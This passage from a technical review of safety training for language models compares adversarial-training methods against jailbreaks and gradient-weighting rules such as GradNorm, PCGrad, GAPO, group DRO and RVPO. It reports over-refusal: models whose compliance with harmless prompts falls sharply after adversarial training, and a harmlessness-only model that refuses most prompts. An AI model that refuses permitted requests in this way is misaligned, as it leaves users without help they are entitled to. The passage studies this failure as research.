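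Qwen2.5-7B became much safer with little loss of compliance. Llama-3.1-8B answered slightly more of the XSTest prompts than before, but its compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, even though its training requests also came from WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues call the loss of compliance slight, which understates it.

Two other parts of the method mattered more than the adaptive attacker. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attack success rose from 8.5% to 16.6% when the researchers stopped improving the attacker, to 30.8% when the judge scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them, and to 49.5% when the training examples came from the current models instead of from models whose parameters were running averages of past ones.

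### What each method changes

| Method | Worst-case set | Weighting of harmful examples | Helpfulness term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Embedding changes to fixed requests | Equal | Loss on ordinary conversations |
| CAPO | Same as CAT | Equal | None, only a reference model on harmful requests |
| MixAT | Embedding changes to requests and paraphrases | Equal | Same as CAT |
| WARDEN | Same as the method it modifies | More weight on high losses | Same as the method it modifies |
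| DAT | Embedding changes to generated prompts | Equal | KL divergence from the original model on ordinary prompts |
| AdvGame | Rewrites by a trained attacker | Equal | Preference loss on harmless requests, also under attack |

The largest gains in robustness came from changing the worst-case set, but the studies used different attacks, judges and test prompts, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. WARDEN's weights could be applied to DAT's prompts, but nobody has tested this.

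All the evidence in this section comes from open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Within that range, increasing model size did not solve over-refusal. Qwen2.5-32B, the largest, answered 98.8% of XSTest before adversarial training, 42.0% after CAT and 47.2% after MixAT.

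## How weights are set and how one objective swamps the other

When Xhonneux and colleagues first combined their losses, the "away" loss tended to dominate training, although its weight was half that of the utility loss. A term's influence depends on its weight and on the size and direction of its gradient, which both change as the model learns. Several training rules therefore adjust the weights during training, based on measurements from the run.

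### Nominal and effective weights

Take the mixture (1 − w) · L_avg + w · L_worst, and let G_avg and G_worst be the norms (lengths) of the two gradients. The worst-case term's share of the summed gradient norms, its effective weight, is

w·G_worst / ( (1 − w)·G_avg + w·G_worst ).

With G_avg = 1 and G_worst = 99, the nominal weight w is a poor guide to this share.

| Nominal weight w | Effective weight |
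|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 99% |

The effective weight also changes during training. If G_worst falls to 9 while w stays at 0.01, the worst-case term's share drops from 50% to 8%. Adam, the most common optimiser, doesn't correct for this because it rescales the gradient only after the terms are added.

The size of a loss is only a rough guide to the size of its gradient, since a large loss that no small change in the parameters can reduce has a gradient of zero. But when one loss is on a larger scale than another, its gradient is often larger too. In *GradNorm*, Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained one network on two artificial tasks that differed mainly in scale, with outputs 100 times as large in the second task. With equal weights, the second task kept the network from learning the first.

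### Schedules and GradNorm

A schedule changes the weight with time and measures nothing. A simple one raises w in a straight line from 0 to a final value. Early certified training, as De Palma and colleagues recount, moved from the clean loss to the certified loss in this way while the perturbation radius grew from zero to its target. (The risk schedules in CeSoR and RA-RLHF lower α on the same principle.)

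A gradual schedule can still change the training signal abruptly. Suppose the average-case gradient has norm 1, the worst-case gradient has norm 99, and the worst-case weight w rises linearly from 0 to 0.5 over 10,000 steps. The worst-case term then supplies half of the summed weighted norms by step 200 and 90% by about step 1,700.

GradNorm, the method of Chen and colleagues, adjusts the weights by gradient size and learning speed. For each term i it computes the loss as a fraction of its starting value, then divides by the average of these fractions to get r_i. A term that is learning slowly has an r_i above 1. The target for the norm of that term's weighted gradient is

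(average norm over all terms) · r_i^s,

where the developer chooses the exponent s. The algorithm nudges each weight to bring the actual norm closer to the target, then rescales the weights so that their sum stays constant. With s at zero, it simply tries to make all the norms equal.

Suppose the average-case loss has fallen to 50% of its starting value and the worst-case loss to 90%. With s = 1.5, the worst-case gradient should be (0.9/0.5)^1.5, or about 2.4, times as long as the average-case gradient. If the raw gradient norms are 1 for the average case and 99 for the worst case, this requires w = 0.024.

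GradNorm gives more weight to objectives that are learned slowly, which may not suit a safety objective. An adversarial loss can stay high because the network is too small to lower it much further, and GradNorm would then keep giving it extra weight at the expense of the other objectives.

Chen and colleagues tested GradNorm on photographs of rooms, using one network to predict depth, object labels and surface orientation.

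| Weights | Depth error | Labelling error | Orientation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.944 | 70.1 | 0.192 |
| GradNorm, s = 1.5 | 0.925 | 67.8 | 0.174 |
| Fixed, taken from a GradNorm run | 0.939 | 67.5 | 0.171 |

GradNorm beat equal weights on all three tasks. But a new network trained with GradNorm's time-averaged weights, held fixed, did slightly better than GradNorm on two of them. Most of the benefit evidently came from finding good weights rather than from changing them during training.

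### Conflicting gradients

Equal weights don't prevent a step that lowers one loss from raising the other. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradients of the average-case and worst-case losses are (1, 0) and (−3, 1). With a weight of 0.5 on each loss, the combined gradient is (−1, 0.5), and a gradient descent step of size η changes the parameters by η·(1, −0.5). For a small step, each loss changes by approximately the dot product of its gradient with that movement, so the worst-case loss falls by 3.5η and the average-case loss rises by η.

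Changing the weight w to a value between 0.231 and 0.25 would lower both losses. Below that range the worst-case loss rises, and above it the average-case loss rises.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Here it is −0.95. They do not consider conflict harmful in itself, because a small enough step along the summed gradient still lowers the total loss. They think it does damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the gradients change quickly as the parameters move. A full step then improves the dominant objective less than the gradient predicted and worsens the other more.

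Their remedy, PCGrad, removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If g_i · g_j is negative, it replaces g_i with

g_i − ( g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖² ) · g_j,

and does the same for g_j, using the original g_i. In the example the dot product is −3. The average-case gradient becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 · (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and the worst-case gradient becomes (−3, 1) + 3 · (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (0.1, 1.3), and a small step against it lowers the average-case loss by 0.1η and the worst-case loss by η.

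PCGrad changes the gradients only when they conflict, so it doesn't prevent swamping when gradients with norms of 1 and 99 are at a right angle. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and training stops. PCGrad also lowers the total loss more slowly. In the example, a small PCGrad step lowers the sum of the losses by 1.1η, compared with 5η for a step using the unaltered gradient sum, (−2, 1).

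Yu and colleagues prove that a PCGrad step can do better than an ordinary gradient step if the gradients conflict strongly enough, the curvature is high, and the step size is above a threshold. That threshold is at least 2/L, where L limits how fast the gradient can change. Their convergence proof for two convex losses requires a step size of at most 1/L, so the two results never apply to the same step. With more than two objectives, the order of the projections also affects the result. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a rival method, points out that PCGrad works well only with a random order and suggests that removing the "conflicting" part may not always be right.

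### MGDA and GAPO

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) sets the weights to make the combined gradient as short as possible. The resulting update lowers every loss by the same amount, to first order, unless no direction lowers them all. In the example, this gives w = 4/17, or about 0.235.

MGDA can let the objective with the smaller gradient swamp the other. For perpendicular gradients with norms of 1 and 99, the shortest combination gives the larger gradient a weight w of about 0.0001, so the smaller gradient supplies 99% of the sum of the weighted norms. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that a small gradient often belongs to an objective that has little left to gain. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its norm raised to the power p before finding the shortest combination. With p = 1 every gradient has length 1, and with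 p = 2 the longest becomes the shortest.

The next table shows these rules applied to the two example gradients, with the weights scaled to sum to one and the changes in multiples of η.

| Rule | Implied w | Average-case loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.5 | +1.00 | −3.50 |
| MGDA | 0.235 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Equal norms, or GAPO with p = 1 | 0.240 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| PCGrad, or GAPO with p = 2 | 0.245 | −0.02 | −0.19 |

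The adaptive rules are all in the narrow range where both losses fall, and they differ mainly in which loss falls faster. Some rules share a row because their updates always point in the same direction when two gradients conflict. GAPO at p = 1 has the same direction as a sum of gradients scaled to equal length, and GAPO at p = 2 has the same direction as PCGrad.

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. To save memory, they computed the objectives' weights from the last layer's gradients only. They scored the results with the same two models and negated the cost so that higher is better in every column.

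| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, p = 2 | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The model trained only for harmlessness refused most prompts. GAPO was a much better compromise, although the cost model still classified about one response in six as harmful. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less informative than it looks because the starting model already had a mean cost below zero on these prompts, so a cost limit near zero required almost no improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that the Lagrange multiplier fell quickly and that the reward then dominated training.

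A variant called P-GAPO lets the developer set the balance. It scales each gradient to length 1, multiplies it by a preference weight and adds the results, so the effective weights equal the nominal ones. P-GAPO did better than an ordinary weighted sum of the two rewards in most cases when the preference for helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8.

### Group DRO

Group DRO sets the weights by the current loss of each group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into known groups and minimise the highest group loss. In the terms used earlier, the ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups. Switching abruptly to whichever group is currently worst was unstable in their tests, so they give each group a weight q_g and update it gradually:

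q_g ← q_g · exp( η_q · loss_g ), then divide all the weights by their sum.

Training multiplies each example's gradient by its group's weight, q_g. Past losses accumulate in q_g, much as past violations do in a Lagrange multiplier. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses differ by a steady 1.0, then with η_q = 0.01 the group with the higher loss has 73% of the weight after 100 updates and 99% after 500.

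The researchers used three datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show water birds on land. In CelebA the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men are the rarest group. In MultiNLI the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. Each cell gives average accuracy on test data, then accuracy on the worst group.

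| Data | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8% / 6.7% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6% / 25.0% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
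| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

With standard regularisation, group DRO made no difference on CelebA and almost none on MultiNLI. These networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example, including those in the rarest group. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, so is its gradient, and multiplying it by a larger weight changes very little. Both objectives are then satisfied on the training data, and the failures appear only on new examples. (Waterbirds is a partial exception, since group DRO gained 17 points there despite a perfect fit.)

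Regularisation, through a strong penalty on large network weights or by stopping training early, keeps the network from fitting everything. The network then has to lose accuracy somewhere, and the objective determines where. Ordinary training lost it on the rare groups, so on Waterbirds and CelebA regularisation alone made its worst-group accuracy even lower. Group DRO preserved accuracy on those groups and reduced average accuracy by at most about 3 points.

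Small groups are also easier to memorise, so their training losses understate their test losses. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, the correction raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, the model did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

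A simpler method gives every group the same total weight throughout training. After tuning, its worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds, 83.3% on CelebA and 64.8% on MultiNLI, compared with 91.4%, 88.9% and 77.7% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it was slightly worse than ordinary training, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group. For convex losses, the group DRO solution is always a minimiser under some set of fixed weights, but for neural networks such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which the best worst-case loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted sum gives a worst-case loss of 1.0. Weighted sums could not reach Policy C, from the first section, for a similar reason.

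### RVPO

A chatbot's training may combine many rewards, such as accuracy, completeness and format. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise responses that do well on some rewards and badly on others. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt. For each reward j, the algorithm subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation to get a standardised score Z_j. An earlier method, GDPO, averages these scores. RVPO replaces the average over the M rewards with a soft minimum:

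A = −(1/k) · ln( (1/M) · Σ exp(−k·Z_j) ).

A approaches the mean score as k approaches zero and the lowest score as k grows. For small k, it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance across rewards. If one response scores 1 and −1 on two rewards and another scores 0 on both, their means are equal, but at k = 1 the uneven response gets −0.43 and the even one gets 0. The uneven response's score of −1 then has 88% of the influence on A.

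The formula is the KL dual from the section on distributionally robust reinforcement learning, with 1/k as the temperature and the rewards in place of the training examples. "Worst" here means the worst criterion for a given response. RVPO has no special handling for a rare response that fails every criterion.

The researchers, who work at Apple, trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, and a judge model checked the answers against 5 to 17 criteria per prompt. They raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training. The table gives scores from the October 2026 version of the paper on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. Each cell shows the best saved model's score and then the final model's, averaged over five runs.

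| Model size | Mean (GDPO) | Minimum | Soft minimum (RVPO) | One overall score from the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.136 | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.167 / 0.072 |
| 7B | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.190 / 0.041 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.196 / 0.160 |
| 14B | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.243 / 0.157 | 0.254 / 0.217 | 0.242 / 0.143 |

RVPO's clearest advantage over GDPO was that its models deteriorated less late in training. Among the best 14B models, it led the plain minimum and the single overall score by only about 0.01, and the standard deviation between RVPO's runs was 0.017. Montero and colleagues also chose the schedule for k by its HealthBench score at 7B. In that search, which used one run per setting, raising k from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, while raising it from 1 to 2 gave zero.

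In the experiments, the training data label some criteria essential, with a weight of 1.0, and others optional, with a weight of 0.3. Multiplying a reward by 0.3 also multiplies its standard deviation by 0.3, so standardising cancels the weight. Applying the weights after standardising instead raised the final score of plain GDPO from 0.026 to 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204. These were single runs, but they suggest that fixed weights applied after standardising could achieve much of the soft minimum's effect.

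### Noisy labels and outliers

Rules that give more weight to high losses do so whether an example is hard or mislabelled. Suppose 20% of the labels in one group are wrong at random. Even the best possible predictions then leave an average loss of about 0.5 in that group. If the other group's loss falls to 0.1, group DRO with η_q at 0.01 will put 98% of the weight on the noisy group after another 1,000 updates, though the model has nothing more to learn from it. A large network may then start to memorise the wrong labels. A single mislabelled outlier can have a similar effect under CVaR or a KL ambiguity set, which weight individual examples.

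Montero and colleagues measured this effect by corrupting the judge's verdicts on one criterion that models usually failed. When each verdict had a 50% chance of being flipped, that criterion received 2.1 times an equal share of the weight under the plain minimum and 1.2 times under RVPO. Without noise, it received close to an equal share under both. This is probably because when nearly all responses fail a criterion, each failure is close to the group's mean, so its standardised score is only slightly below zero. When verdicts are random, about half the responses fail, and each failure scores about −1, which is often low enough to be the minimum.

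The noise had no detectable effect on HealthBench scores, but the test covered only 3B models and independent random errors. A judge that consistently misreads one kind of harmless answer could do more damage, because the model can learn to avoid that kind of answer altogether.

### Fixed or adaptive weights

Two large studies from 2022 cast doubt on whether adaptive rules are worth the trouble. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma et al., 2022) compared a plain, equally weighted sum with PCGrad, MGDA and other specialised optimisers on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks. No optimiser consistently beat the plain sum when it was trained with the regularisation and stabilising techniques that are standard for single tasks. On a problem with 40 tasks, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data.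 On 50 robot tasks, training took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad.

Kurin and colleagues also show that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at every step. In the two-gradient example, its result (0.1, 1.3) equals 4 times the first gradient plus 1.3 times the second. They suggest that many of these optimisers help mainly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less compute.

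Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed weights instead of leaving them equal. For a model translating English into French and Chinese, they tried nine weightings and six learning rates. GradNorm, PCGrad, MGDA and two other methods all ended up on the same Pareto front as the fixed weights, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had much less data, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 beat every adaptive method on new text.

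Poor tuning may explain many of the gains reported earlier. Xin and colleagues found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better just because its developers tuned it more thoroughly. The AdvIBP comparison in certified training had a similar problem.

The two studies disagree about equal weights. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, the loss for labelling objects is about ten times the loss for estimating depth. Kurin and colleagues found that an equally weighted sum of the losses worked as well as anything else, but Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2.

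More recent work mostly supports tuned weights. Yang, Ikemura and colleagues (2025), in *AutoScale*, trained a network on three Cityscapes tasks. With equal weights, it performed 10.6% worse on average than separate networks, and with GradNorm 12.1% worse. The best of 20 fixed weightings performed 1.4% better than separate networks, but finding it took 20 training runs. Across 19 weightings, those that performed well tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length and losses of similar size. AutoScale uses this pattern to choose weights during the first part of a run and then holds them fixed. Yang and colleagues report that it consistently outperformed existing methods without needing the search, but a correlation across weightings on a few vision datasets doesn't prove that balanced gradients are best for other problems.

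The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) also notes that equal weights can serve some tasks poorly. *SIMS* (2026) agrees that separate gradients require a lot of memory and computation, but rejects the linear sum because it can miss solutions on non-convex Pareto fronts. It therefore combines the losses into a single objective in a way that doesn't depend on their scales.

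For safety training, it matters whether an adaptive rule balances the given losses or changes the objective. GradNorm, PCGrad and GAPO are designed to find a good compromise between given losses, and there is strong evidence that a tuned fixed sum can match such methods on supervised tasks. Group DRO and RVPO change the objective from an average to something closer to a minimum, and neither 2022 study tested that kind of change. Group DRO's 13-point lead over equal group weights on MultiNLI is evidence in its favour, but Sagawa and colleagues compared it with only one choice of fixed weights, and a search over many might have narrowed the gap.

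### Measuring swamping in a run

The total loss can fall even while one objective swamps the other, because the larger term may account for all of the fall. The developer therefore needs to record each loss separately, on training data and on held-out data. Both are needed because, as Sagawa's results show, the worst-group loss can be near zero in training but high on new data. In that case the network has memorised the group, and putting more weight on it will not help.

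The second measurement is the norm of each term's gradient after multiplying by its weight. Yu and colleagues summarise the balance between two norms a and b as 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 1 when they are equal and close to 0 when one is much larger. For norms of 1 and 99 it is 0.02. Each term's gradient needs its own backward pass, but measuring the gradients on one shared layer every few hundred steps is usually enough to see a trend.

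A small gradient from one loss term can also mean that the model has already learned what it can from that term. To check, the developer can briefly train a copy of the model on that term alone. If the term's held-out loss falls quickly, the other term was swamping it.

The cosine between the two terms' gradients shows whether they conflict. A single batch gives a noisy estimate, so the average over many batches is more reliable. Changing the weights doesn't change the cosine at a given point in training, but it does change the path training takes from there. If the cosine stays strongly negative, only a narrow range of weights will improve both losses.

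Finally, the developer can train several models with different weights and compare them on both objectives. The weights should be spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, because with norms of 1 and 99, an evenly spaced search starting at 0.1 would begin with the worst-case term making up 92% of the total. Each weight also needs its own tuned learning rate and more than one random seed. If results hardly change over a hundredfold range of w, one term probably dominates throughout. If they jump between two neighbouring weights and finer steps don't fill the gap, the Pareto front may be non-convex there, and a constraint or Tchebycheff weighting could reach compromises that the weighted sum can't.
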